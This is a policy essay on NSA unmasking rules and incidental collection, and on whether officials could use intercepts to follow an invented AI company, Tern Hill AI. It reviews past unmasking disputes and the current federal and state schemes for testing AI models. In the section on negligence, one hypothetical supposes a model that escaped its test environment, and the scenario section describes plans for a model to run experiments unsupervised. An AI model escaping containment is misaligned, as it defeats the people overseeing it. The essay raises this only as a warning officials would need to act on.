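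Hersman also describes a loss of trust. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline over a security dispute, and the company did not restore access until 30 June. Soon after such a dispute, a company may be reluctant to let officials inspect its networks, even when they are there to help.

Defense One reports that the White House has told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to better protect American quantum computing research from foreign spies. The White House has also asked national security agencies to help protect AI, but it had not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI when the House intelligence committee heard from former officials in July.

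According to Horizon, CISA also lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) found that the agency was missing from public discussion of the task force, and quoted experts who feared its absence would make it harder to work with the companies that run essential services. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) describes a proposal to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of protecting it. The designation would give AI companies access to more federal help, but a depleted agency might struggle to provide it.

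Meserole disagrees with part of this programme because he thinks that improving existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions, and that too much technical information could make the few important warnings hard to find. He has a good point about volume, but existing channels will not solve the problem of secrecy unless they include people with clearances and a quick way to agree on an unclassified warning.

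Outsiders cannot judge how often warnings fail, because a successful one usually leaves no public trace. The count of unmasked identities covers what the NSA gave other agencies, not whether anyone warned the victims. ODNI could provide a better measure of protection by publishing the number of companies warned each year and the typical time from report to warning, without naming the companies.

### Telling a company and telling others about it

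Tern Hill can protect itself if the FBI tells it that hackers have its passwords. But if the NSA tells a Treasury official the same thing, what the official learns about the company might affect how the government treats it, for instance if the official is deciding whether to buy its software.

Warning a company and investigating it are hard to separate in practice, because the NSA usually has to tell another agency about Tern Hill before that agency can warn it. A former NSA official told Kingston and Ferran that the FBI may want a name for either purpose. An agent who receives Tern Hill's name for a warning might also notice that the company's security is weaker than it promised the Pentagon. The company's main protection here is that the FBI must get the NSA's permission before sharing the name further. The published count does not separate the two uses.

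If the hackers' message lists six AI labs, the FBI should tell each lab only about the threat to itself. Tern Hill does not need to know that a competitor has lost its passwords, and might use the information to win over the competitor's customers. The FBI can describe the hackers' methods to all six without identifying the other victims.

It is harder to decide whether to warn Tern Hill about the foreign fund's plan to hire one of its researchers. Tern Hill would probably like to know, but the warning would identify a private person to their employer, and that person may never have heard of the fund. The company might pass the researcher over for promotion or cut off their access to its models. On the facts in the original message, the FBI should at most tell Tern Hill that foreign state funds are recruiting in its field. If the researcher had agreed to bring the company's code to the fund,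 the FBI would have a reason to give the name, though it might first want time to investigate without the researcher knowing.

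## Disputes over unmasking since 2016

Public disputes over unmasking have concerned people around Donald Trump rather than companies. They began with intercepted telephone calls in December 2016, and much of the confusion since then comes from treating three different acts as one: an official asking an agency to release a masked name, an agency sharing a name it never masked, and someone leaking a name to a journalist, which is usually a crime if the information is classified.

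### Michael Flynn's calls with the Russian ambassador

Michael Flynn, a retired general, was due to become Trump's national security adviser. On 29 December 2016 President Obama announced sanctions on Russia for interfering in the election. The same day, Flynn spoke by phone with Sergey Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, and asked that Russia not escalate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), Kislyak was a target of US surveillance, so the government collected Flynn's half of the conversation incidentally.

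On 12 January 2017 a Washington Post columnist reported that Michael Flynn had been in contact with the Russian ambassador, Sergey Kislyak. Flynn told Vice President-elect Mike Pence that he and Kislyak had not discussed sanctions. Flynn resigned in February, after the newspaper reported that they had, and later pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI. The Justice Department moved to drop the case in May 2020, and Trump pardoned him that November.

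Flynn's name was never masked in the first report on his calls with the Russian ambassador, though Trump's supporters suspected that an Obama official had unmasked it and given it to the Post. Fox News' *Which agency was really behind the surveillance of Michael Flynn?* cites a congressional source who said that the report already contained his name. The Hill's *Flynn’s name was never ‘masked’ on key intelligence document* cites former officials who told the Post that his name and position were relevant to understanding the report. That is plausible, because a reader who saw only "a named U.S. person" could not have known whether the ambassador had discussed sanctions with a lobbyist who had no influence or with the incoming national security adviser, who could affect what Russia did next.

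### Devin Nunes and Susan Rice

On 22 March 2017 Devin Nunes, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, announced that intelligence agencies had incidentally collected information about members of Trump's transition team. He said that the collection appeared to be legal, but that the agencies' reports had spread details of little intelligence value and that officials had unmasked some of the names. He then briefed Trump. Nunes had viewed the material at the White House the day before his announcement, which made it harder to present his findings as independent of Trump, whom they helped.

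Twelve days later, Eli Lake reported in Bloomberg that White House lawyers had found that Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, had made dozens of requests for names in reports linked to Trump's transition and campaign. The Washington Free Beacon's *FLASHBACK* contrasted this with Rice's statement on 22 March that she knew nothing about what Nunes had described. Kingston and Ferran note that Rice has denied acting for political reasons or leaking sensitive information. Lake pointed out that the legal standard was fairly broad, and TheBlaze (2017) concluded from his column that the requests were probably safe from a legal challenge.

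That September, CNN reported one of the explanations Rice had given House investigators. She said the crown prince of Abu Dhabi had come to New York during the transition without informing the US government, and she wanted to know why. Knowing whom he met would help answer that question, but an outgoing official would also learn which of the new president's advisers were already dealing with a foreign leader. A request can therefore have a good intelligence reason and still produce politically useful information.

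Nunes was right that agencies had collected information about members of the transition team and that officials had obtained names, but neither fact showed that anyone had broken the rules.

### The list of officials in 2020

The dispute resumed in May 2020, when Richard Grenell, the acting Director of National Intelligence, declassified a list of people connected with requests for Flynn's name. Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Johnson published it. According to WISH-TV, Trump called the list "a massive thing", though the senators said they were not accusing Joe Biden, who was on it, of wrongdoing.

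The document is easy to misread because it describes the listed officials in two ways. The covering memorandum by the NSA's director, Nakasone (2020), *Follow-up Unmasking Requests re Former National Security Advisor*, refers to officials "who submitted requests", but the attached page says they "may have received" Flynn's name. According to that page, 16 authorized individuals made the requests on the officials' behalf, and the NSA could not confirm that the officials had seen the name.

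John Bash, who later reviewed the requests, counted 49 entries on the list, covering 39 officials. If only 16 people submitted requests, at least 23 of the 39 officials did not submit one themselves. A single report could also produce many entries. Six Treasury officials appear on 14 December 2016, and a large group from the American mission to NATO appears the next day. They probably received the same few reports, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how many separate inquiries there were into Flynn.

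About 40 of the entries are dated before 29 December, so those requests cannot have concerned the call about sanctions. Yet the Inquirer, like much of the coverage, explained the unmasking as a way to identify the person in Kislyak's intercepted conversations. Biden's entry is dated 12 January 2017, the day the Post's column appeared, which made a connection between the two look more likely than it was.

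### What John Bash found

Attorney General William Barr asked Bash to examine unmasking requests made between March 2016 and January 2017. CNN (2020) reported in October that the review had ended without a public report or a finding of substantive wrongdoing. The report stayed secret until a journalist's lawsuit forced its release in 2022 (BuzzFeed News, *Here's The DOJ Report*).

Bash and a team of six obtained the records of requests, read the intelligence reports that seemed relevant and interviewed 20 people who had prepared briefings or submitted requests for them. He found no evidence that senior officials had sought names for political or other improper reasons. He found no request made before the election for the identity of an apparent associate of Trump's campaign. Most election-related requests concerned victims of hacking, including organisations.

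Bash found that the leak about Flynn's calls with Kislyak could not have come from an unmasking request. The FBI told him that before the inauguration it had not issued any report that described the calls and masked Flynn's name, and the unmasking records contained no request matching such a report. Other information showed that the FBI had shared transcripts containing Flynn's name outside the bureau. Bash did not investigate whether the FBI should have shared them or who told the press.

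The evidence shows that officials received Flynn's name through requests about other reports, that the FBI shared the call transcripts with his name unmasked, and that somebody leaked details of the calls. It does not identify the leaker, and it rules out the link between unmasking and the leak that made the affair famous.

Grenell rejected one of Bash's central findings, that intelligence briefers had made nearly all the requests on senior officials' behalf. The Washington Examiner's *US attorney said Flynn’s name was not masked before leak* quotes his reply that "the principals HAD to make the request", meaning the senior officials. But the list Grenell had declassified states that other people made requests for them. The records Bash obtained were also consistent with the briefers' account that they asked for names in advance. All but one of the requests that would have given a senior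 official Flynn's name came from staff preparing a briefing. The exception had a specific justification that matched the contents of the report.

This explanation also accounts for some of the requests attributed to Rice. Her briefer told Bash about making a few requests a month without being asked, when a name seemed important, which alone would add up to dozens a year. Samantha Power, the ambassador to the United Nations, received an especially large number of names because her staff had instructions to unmask every American in every report they gave her.

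Some of what Bash read concerned him. In December 2016 one senior official had asked for the name of a "senior" member of the transition team. Bash could not see why the official needed the name, since the report already said that the person was senior. Still, he thought the official was more likely curious about a report that mentioned the official's own position than politically motivated. He also thought that some of the names briefers had obtained were not clearly necessary. At least one report might have been politically damaging if the names in it had become public.

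He limited his review to whether officials had improper motives and did not assess whether every release met the legal test. He also left out requests by the president, reports that named Americans from the start, and officials who saw names inside the agency that collected them. He warned that a single dishonest request would be hard to detect, because senior officials can nearly always find a plausible reason.

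For campaigns and transitions, Bash suggested requiring approval from both ODNI's general counsel and the head of the Justice Department's national security division. He also proposed telling the next administration's intelligence director and attorney general which names their predecessors had obtained, and said requesters might have to show a "substantial" need. The 2018 unmasking guidance already had some safeguards for transitions, but the published rules do not include Bash's stronger proposals.

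### Tucker Carlson and the meaning of "target"

In June 2021 Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, said that the NSA was monitoring his communications to take him off the air. The agency replied within a day that it had never targeted him. The Record reported the following month, citing people familiar with an internal review, that foreigners or other third parties had mentioned Carlson and that officials had then unmasked his name.

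The NSA's inspector general investigated, but the report became public only in June 2026, heavily redacted, after the Cato Institute sued. In *The NSA, Tucker Carlson, and Me*, Eddington (2026) writes that the report supports the agency's denial but leaves unclear whether the NSA holds any of Carlson's communications from incidental collection. Eddington, a Cato fellow and former CIA analyst, is suing the NSA. He has good reason to call the denial "carefully cabined", since a person can appear in many reports without being a target.

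He also objects that the NSA answered a television host even though it normally refuses to confirm or deny having records about someone. An AI company would probably get the usual refusal. It could not use the Privacy Act, under which Eddington first asked for his records, because that law gives rights only to individuals. If the NSA did tell the company that it had never been a target, the company still would not know whether officials had requested its name.

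### Intercepts and the leadership of the agencies

A more recent dispute was over whether Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had shown an intercept to too few people. An intelligence employee complained about her in May 2025. CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* reports that the NSA had intercepted two foreigners discussing a person close to Trump, and that Gabbard had shared information about the call with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said Gabbard gave Wiles a paper copy and told the NSA to send the details only to her instead of circulating a report.

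Gabbard's office said all her actions were lawful, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). The acting inspector general at the time, a career official, found one of the employee's two allegations not credible and could not assess the other. The Republican chairmen of the intelligence committees dismissed the complaint after reading a redacted version. Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said the redactions were too heavy for him to judge the complaint. The public evidence therefore does not establish that Gabbard restricted the report for political reasons.

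The intercept resembled the fund manager's message because two foreigners were talking about someone who was not on the call. Analysts could not tell whether the conversation was gossip or deliberate misinformation. If Bakaj's account is right, the details reached the White House outside the normal distribution of reports, and so without the written justification that an unmasking request requires.

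Gabbard announced her resignation in May 2026, citing her husband's cancer. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, the housing finance official, to replace her temporarily. Mitchell (2026) notes in *Trump Announces Shocking New Acting Director of National Intelligence* that Pulte had pursued mortgage-fraud referrals against Trump's opponents, including Senator Adam Schiff. Richman (2026) argues in *Pulte Appointment Underscores Need to Reform Section 702 Spying*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the choice showed why warrantless surveillance needed new limits. Democrats' objections to Pulte contributed to Section 702's lapse that June. In July the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as permanent director by 51 votes to 47 (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026).

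Critics feared what Pulte might do as director but did not show that he had misused intelligence. The director has the final say on sensitive unmasking requests about members of Congress but does not decide ordinary ones. Pulte could therefore have decided whether to release the name of a senator he had accused of fraud.

### What carries over to companies

None of the investigations described above documents a case in which an official unmasked a company's name to harm or exploit the company. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because none of the investigators was looking for such a case. Bash was studying an election, and the Carlson report concerned one journalist. The official statistics could not have revealed a case at the time of the Flynn affair either because, as Bash points out, ODNI's annual counts left out corporations until the report for 2017.

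Bash doubted that anyone could systematically exploit unmasking, and his main reason applies to companies too. An unmasking request does not let a reader search the NSA's stored messages. The reader has to wait until a foreign target mentions the company, the NSA happens to collect the message, and an analyst decides it belongs in a report. Even then, the reader sees only "a named U.S. company". Someone hoping to collect damaging information about Tern Hill AI, the invented company, would have little control over what turned up.

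This protection is weaker in a small industry, where an official who follows AI may be able to guess which report concerns Tern Hill and request unmasking to confirm the guess. The official also has more possible excuses for the request than in most industries, because a leading AI company may matter to export controls, foreign investment, military procurement and cyber defence.

A company's name can also reach political officials for proper reasons. Bash found that senior White House staff often appeared as recipients of names in reports on hacking because they exchanged unclassified emails with organisations that foreign hackers had attacked, and needed to know which messages might be dangerous. If hackers broke into Tern Hill's email, the same reasoning would justify telling every White House official who corresponds with the company about the breach. Some of those officials might be writing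 rules for Tern Hill, and they would do so knowing that its security had failed.

The Flynn case also shows why records of unmasking requests cannot be the only safeguard. The most damaging disclosure involved a name that the FBI had never masked, so there was no request to examine. If an NSA report names Tern Hill without masking, an investigator would have to find out who read the report, and that may be many more people than would have received an unmasked name.

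### Helping a rival or moving a market

Suppose a report uses files that a foreign hacker stole to describe how Tern Hill trains its newest model. An official who once worked for a competitor obtains the company's name and tells a former colleague which of Tern Hill's methods worked. Several laws prohibit this. FISA allows federal employees to use or disclose the information only for lawful purposes, and separate criminal laws protect trade secrets and classified communications intelligence. The NSA also has a record of who received the name.

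That record helps only if somebody suspects a leak. The official could pass on the useful part in one sentence, without copying a document or mentioning Tern Hill. A sudden improvement in a competitor's training would have many innocent explanations, including its own research and engineers changing jobs.

Financial misuse would leave more evidence, because brokers keep records of trades. An official might learn that hackers had stolen a company's most valuable model and sell its shares before the news came out. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that federal employees are subject to insider-trading law. Even if Tern Hill is privately owned, the official could trade shares in a listed company that has invested heavily in it. But a financial regulator investigating a suspicious sale of those shares would see no obvious connection with a classified report about Tern Hill. Investigators would need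 to compare trading records with the NSA's list of recipients to find the connection.

An official could also move the market by leaking the break-in to a reporter, and the Flynn affair suggests that the leaker might not be identified. The leak in that case was conspicuous and led to Flynn's resignation as national security adviser, yet years of argument about unmasking did not establish who was responsible. Bash acknowledged that leaks are often hard to investigate and prosecute.

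### Leverage over a company in dispute with the government

The conflict between Anthropic and the Defense Department in early 2026 shows why companies might worry about leverage. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* explains that Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for essentially any lawful purpose. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) cites a New York Times story reporting that the talks broke down over the analysis of commercial data about Americans, such as location and web-browsing records. It also cites a New Yorker story suggesting that Anthropic would have accepted the use of its tools on Section 702 material.

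At the end of February, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the dispute was more about "personalities and politics" than policy.

No public evidence suggests that intercepted communications were involved in this dispute. The dispute is relevant because the department that wanted concessions from Anthropic also contains the NSA. A Pentagon negotiator may not search the NSA's databases and must justify a request for a masked name like anyone else. But the NSA's director, who has ultimate authority over such requests at the agency, works for the Secretary of Defense.

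Suppose Tern Hill is in a similar fight with the Pentagon. An NSA report says that a foreign investment fund has privately decided not to invest more in "a named U.S. company" unless the company keeps its government contracts. If the Pentagon's negotiator learned that this was Tern Hill, the department could hold out for better terms, knowing that the company had few alternatives.

A request made to gain a bargaining advantage would fail the legal test, but the dispute could give officials a better reason to request the name. If the Pentagon were assessing whether Tern Hill was a supply-chain risk, officials would have a duty to examine its dependence on foreign investors. An NSA reviewer might reasonably approve the request, and the name could then influence the negotiations even if the requester was honest.

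Rules against political misuse would not necessarily help. According to Bash, the NSA may not send information to the White House "for the purpose of affecting the political process". Secretly favouring a candidate would clearly break that rule, but pressuring a supplier over contract terms might not, even though it could have larger consequences for how the government uses AI.

Leverage is also harder to detect than a leak because nobody has to publish anything, and a negotiator who uses the fund's secret would look to outsiders like one who is simply stubborn. The permanent record of requests would help an inspector general only if they already had a reason to look.

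Bash's proposals for political campaigns could be adapted to reduce the risk. When a department is suing, regulating or negotiating with a company and asks for a name that may be that company's, a lawyer outside the department could decide whether to grant the request and allow only staff with no role in the dispute to see the answer. The NSA would have to check the name against the department's current disputes, which takes time, so warnings about hacking would need an exception. A well-written justification could still fool the outside lawyer, but the lawyer would not report to the officials who stood to gain from the answer.

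## Whether officials may use this material to follow an AI company's progress

Officials could have good reasons to want to know how fast Tern Hill AI, the invented company, is advancing. If its newest model does most of the company's research engineering, each model could help build the next one sooner, and the government might have little time to prepare. Outsiders cannot easily observe this progress, because it occurs inside the company, often months before a release. Foreigners who invest in Tern Hill, compete with it or break into its network may know something about its progress, and some of what they know may already be in the NSA's database.

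No public evidence shows that an agency has used intercepts to follow an American lab's research. The rules would probably allow a little of this, but not a sustained effort.

### The argument for using what agencies already hold

The argument is that the NSA collected the messages lawfully, so officials may learn from them. For any particular message, this works only if four things are true:

1. The foreigner is a valid target, whatever they happen to know about the lab.
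2. The remark about the lab is foreign intelligence information, or readers need it to understand such information.
3. The person who receives the lab's name needs it for official duties.
4. The remark is accurate and recent enough to be useful.

Agencies now have strong reasons to target foreigners who work on AI. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collection on foreign AI technologies, and on foreign uses of AI and policies that threaten the United States. The memorandum contains no request for intelligence on American labs, and it cannot add AI to the subjects that the surveillance court has approved for Section 702.

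Some of the foreigners who know most about an American lab may therefore be hard to target. A Brazilian engineer who left Tern Hill for a private developer in Singapore might know exactly how Tern Hill's researchers use the model but know nothing about any foreign government. Section 702 probably would not allow the NSA to target this engineer. Executive Order 12333 might, because it defines foreign intelligence more broadly. The NSA would still have to check that the engineer had not become a permanent resident while working in California.

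Reporting a foreign target's remark about a US AI company is usually harder to justify than choosing the target, because facts about a US company must be "necessary to" a foreign intelligence matter. If a foreign finance minister writes that the ministry is doubling its AI budget because Tern Hill's research now runs three times faster, readers may need the detail about Tern Hill to understand the minister's decision. An official following Tern Hill wants that fact for its own sake, but the NSA can usually report it only to explain what a foreign government is doing. Over a year, such reports could still add up to a record of what foreign governments believe about the company's progress.

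Few officials have a duty that requires knowing how fast one lab's research is going. The NSA's director comes closest, because Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the director responsible for deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". But a duty to evaluate Tern Hill's models would meet only half of the test for releasing the company's name. The NSA's minimization procedures also require a ground such as needing the name to understand foreign intelligence.

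The order also creates a problem inside the NSA, which now evaluates the companies' models as well as holding the intercepts. The masking rules mostly control what leaves the agency. The latest published procedures date from 2024, before the order. They limit access to raw messages to staff with the right training, but they contain no published rule separating those staff from the people who test models. If a tester heard about Tern Hill from a colleague, there would be no unmasking request to review.

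Second-hand claims about AI companies are often exaggerated, and even a true one can be hard to interpret. Suppose engineering takes up half the time of a typical research project at Tern Hill, and the model does 80 percent of that engineering almost instantly. The project still needs 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6 of its original time, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. If engineering took up 90 percent, the project would need 0.28 of its original time and research would go about 3.6 times as fast. The fund manager's claim that the model does "most" of the research engineering is consistent with both figures. The claim may also be out of date by the time an analyst finds it.

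A single message could meet all four conditions, but following a company requires many such messages. Officials cannot control when foreigners mention Tern Hill. They can ask the NSA for more messages, but those requests may change the purpose of its collection.

### When a by-product becomes the purpose

Asking for more about Tern Hill does not break the ban on reverse targeting, because the ban concerns the NSA's purpose in choosing a foreign target. But the requests can be evidence of that purpose. Suppose a Treasury official who has read the report about the state fund goes back to the NSA:

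| What the official asks for | How the Section 702 rules probably apply |
|---|---|
| More about the fund's plans for Tern Hill | Allowed, because the request is about the fund |
| Anything the NSA already holds on Tern Hill | The NSA needs a foreign intelligence purpose and its lawyers' approval to search messages for the company |
| A monthly summary of what existing targets say about Tern Hill | This is not reverse targeting, but the NSA would have to justify each search and each fact it reported |
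| New targets who correspond with Tern Hill's staff in California | This is reverse targeting if the aim is to read the staff's messages |
| New targets who discuss Tern Hill among themselves | The ban on reverse targeting may not apply, but each target must be a likely source on an approved subject |
| Continued collection from the manager, who has left the fund and now knows only about Tern Hill | The NSA should stop, because the manager is no longer a likely source on an approved subject |

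The monthly summary is the hardest of these to judge. It involves no new collection, and each item might be defensible by itself, but the official is in effect asking for a file on an American company. The summary could also influence which targets analysts choose later. The procedures require the NSA to design its collection to minimise irrelevant information as far as reasonably feasible, and analysts who preferred targets because those targets often mentioned Tern Hill would be doing the opposite.

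A sensible limit is the point at which requests about the lab start to change what the NSA collects. One follow-up question rarely does that. But if an official asks about Tern Hill every month and the NSA then targets six more foreigners who all do business with it, reviewers should suspect that the NSA chose them to learn about the company. The written justification for each target might look good, so reviewers would have to compare the targets with the official's requests to notice the pattern.

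### A stolen research report

Suppose hackers working for a foreign intelligence service steal a 40-page internal report from Tern Hill. According to the report, projects that used to take the company's researchers three months now take one. The report also explains the training method behind the speedup and describes a plan to let the newest model run experiments overnight with nobody watching. The NSA has lawfully targeted one of the hackers and collects a copy from the hacker's cloud account.

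The NSA may keep the report, probably without a time limit, because foreign spies appear to have targeted Tern Hill. The company could argue that the NSA needs only a record of the theft, but the rules do not require analysts to remove the rest of the report.

The NSA can easily justify reporting the theft. It can also justify reporting what the stolen document says, because the foreign service now knows it too. Officials assessing the damage need to know that the document includes a working training method, which the foreign state may be able to use. They have less need to know that Tern Hill's projects now take one month, unless this helps them estimate how much faster the foreign state's own labs could become. The NSA could issue a short report on the theft for many readers and a restricted one with the technical details.

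The NSA may name Tern Hill to readers who need the name for their official duties. The FBI needs it to investigate the theft and warn the company. A diplomat tracking the foreign intelligence service's methods probably needs only "a named U.S. company".

Passing the material to a regulator is much harder to justify. Executive Order 14409 does not authorise a mandatory licence for AI models, and no federal regulator has the job of approving Tern Hill's research. A state regulator might want to know whether the company had left the overnight experiments out of its safety filings, but checking those filings is not a foreign intelligence purpose. The rule that allows sharing evidence of a crime probably wouldn't apply either, because California and New York enforce their AI safety laws with civil penalties. But if Tern Hill had lied to federal officials about the experiments, that could be a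 federal crime, and the NSA could give the evidence to law enforcement.

**Passing it to a model evaluator.** The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models that companies choose to submit. If the government needs an expert to judge what the foreign service could do with the stolen method, a CAISI evaluator might be the right person and might need the full report. An evaluator who only wants a head start on testing Tern Hill's next model should not get it. The NSA could instead suggest that CAISI check every lab's next model for the ability to run experiments unsupervised. This suggestion would identify nobody, but the NSA would still need a foreign intelligence reason to make it, such as the chance that the foreign state will soon have a similar model.

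Asking Tern Hill would often be simpler. The FBI should warn the company about the theft anyway, and the company could then give an evaluator its own copy or consent to the NSA sharing the stolen one. Under the NSA's procedures, consent is valid only if the company knows enough to understand what the agency may do. Giving Tern Hill that information could reveal how the NSA found the report, and the company might still refuse.

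Congress has another route to this material, because the procedures do not restrict disclosures that the NSA must make to comply with a "specific congressional mandate", such as a subpoena. An intelligence committee could therefore demand what the agencies have learned about automated research at American labs, including details that the NSA could not send to a regulator.

### Negligence or domestic monitoring

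Supporters of using this material would say that ignoring the stolen report is negligent, because the government already has it and unsupervised experiments by a powerful model could endanger people with no connection to Tern Hill. The 9/11 Commission criticised agencies for failing to connect information they already held. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, made a related argument about the lapse of Section 702. He did not think it was a "horrific risk", but Michigan Public (2026) quotes him as saying it was "irresponsible to accept any risk" that the government could control.

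Feith's proposal to identify strategically important companies before China does also lends some support, since officials cannot tell that a start-up has become important without following its progress to some extent. But he would do this through a partnership that offers companies threat intelligence and voluntary security assessments. Stronger obligations could follow for companies that receive classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. He does not propose using intercepts to watch the companies' research.

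Opponents would say that such tracking is domestic monitoring without the safeguards that direct monitoring would require. To intercept Tern Hill's own communications, the government would need a court order under Title I of FISA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the application must describe the information sought and state how long the surveillance will last. The judge would have to refuse the order, because fast research is not evidence that a company is a foreign agent. Officials who followed Tern Hill through its foreign contacts would get some of the same information without having to justify the surveillance to a judge.

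The warrant rule that EFF (2026) and other critics want for Americans' communications would not cover an email in which two foreigners discuss Tern Hill. NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the ban does not help the company either, because incidental collection is authorised and lawful.

The charge of negligence is persuasive when the material contains a specific warning. If the stolen report showed that a model had escaped from its test environment, officials would be wrong to ignore the warning just because a hacker had stolen the report. But they can act on such a warning without keeping a running estimate of how fast Tern Hill's research is going. Routine tracking would give them a little more information, but it would mean building a file on a company they are not allowed to target. It could also make AI companies,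 whose disclosures are usually more useful than what foreigners say about them, less willing to talk to the government.

### What officials can learn from the companies

AI companies already brief the government voluntarily. In April 2026, OpenAI told Axios it had briefed congressional committees several times in one week and the White House once, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models could do. Officials can ask questions at a briefing, but the company decides what to reveal.

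Tests are a better check because evaluators can try the model themselves. The Biden administration had arranged limited safety testing with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to let CAISI test their models before public release. But the public may not see the results. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) refers to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

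Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created a second way for the government to learn about AI companies' models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order calls for protections covering confidentiality, intellectual property and how the government uses this access. A company cannot negotiate such terms when the NSA collects a report from a hacker.

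The order barely addresses the question of automated research. It covers hacking ability, which is only one of the things a model needs to speed up a lab's work. A developer might also keep its best research model for internal use, and then no planned release would start the 30-day period.

A company can refuse to hand over its model, but it "can't decline the label" the NSA assigns, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The executive order does not specify what evidence the NSA may use when a developer won't cooperate, so intercepted information could influence the NSA's decision, subject to FISA's limits. The company might never learn of this, because officials have to share their assessments only "as appropriate".

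The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges models against it, with no outside validation. It proposes having federally funded research centres assess the models while the government makes the final decision. This would also make it harder for the NSA to base a decision on an intercept that no independent expert had seen.

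How well the system works is unclear. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised the voluntary framework in August but not released it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he did not disclose whether any company had provided an unreleased one. The White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download.

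The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. If companies feel unable to refuse the government, officials have less need for intercepts to learn about their models. Using intercepts would also be more dangerous, because the government could use a lab's secrets when deciding whether to press the lab to delay a release.

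State laws require more direct disclosure of what happens inside the labs. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The default schedule is every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the state may pass those reports to the federal government. From January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. These laws do not require companies to report how much AI speeds up their research, and the companies write the summaries themselves. Still, a summary about internal use should reveal more about automated research than a hacking test does.

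A December 2025 executive order seeks to scale back state AI laws that conflict with the Trump administration's preference for lighter rules (Morrison Foerster 2025). If that effort weakened California's reporting duties, federal officials would lose a source of information that raises none of the problems of following a company through intercepts.

### What an intercept could add

An intercept could sometimes help officials check a company's own account. Suppose Tern Hill tells California that people supervise all its experiments, while the stolen report describes a plan for unsupervised ones. Officials would probably not learn about the discrepancy from a briefing. The report is fairly good evidence because the company wrote it for its own staff, but Tern Hill may have abandoned the plan.

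Most of what foreigners say would be a much weaker check, because they often repeat the company's own claims or have seen only its public models. Officials also couldn't conclude anything from silence, since a lab could greatly speed up its research without any foreign target noticing.

Foreign intelligence is most valuable for learning things Tern Hill cannot know, such as whether a foreign government believes the company's claims or has started to use a stolen method. An intercept about the state of the company's own research is more useful as a reason to ask a question. If officials had a proper foreign intelligence reason to raise the matter, they could ask every leading lab whether it lets its models run experiments unsupervised. Asking them all would reveal little about the source, and Tern Hill could explain whether it had ever carried out the plan.
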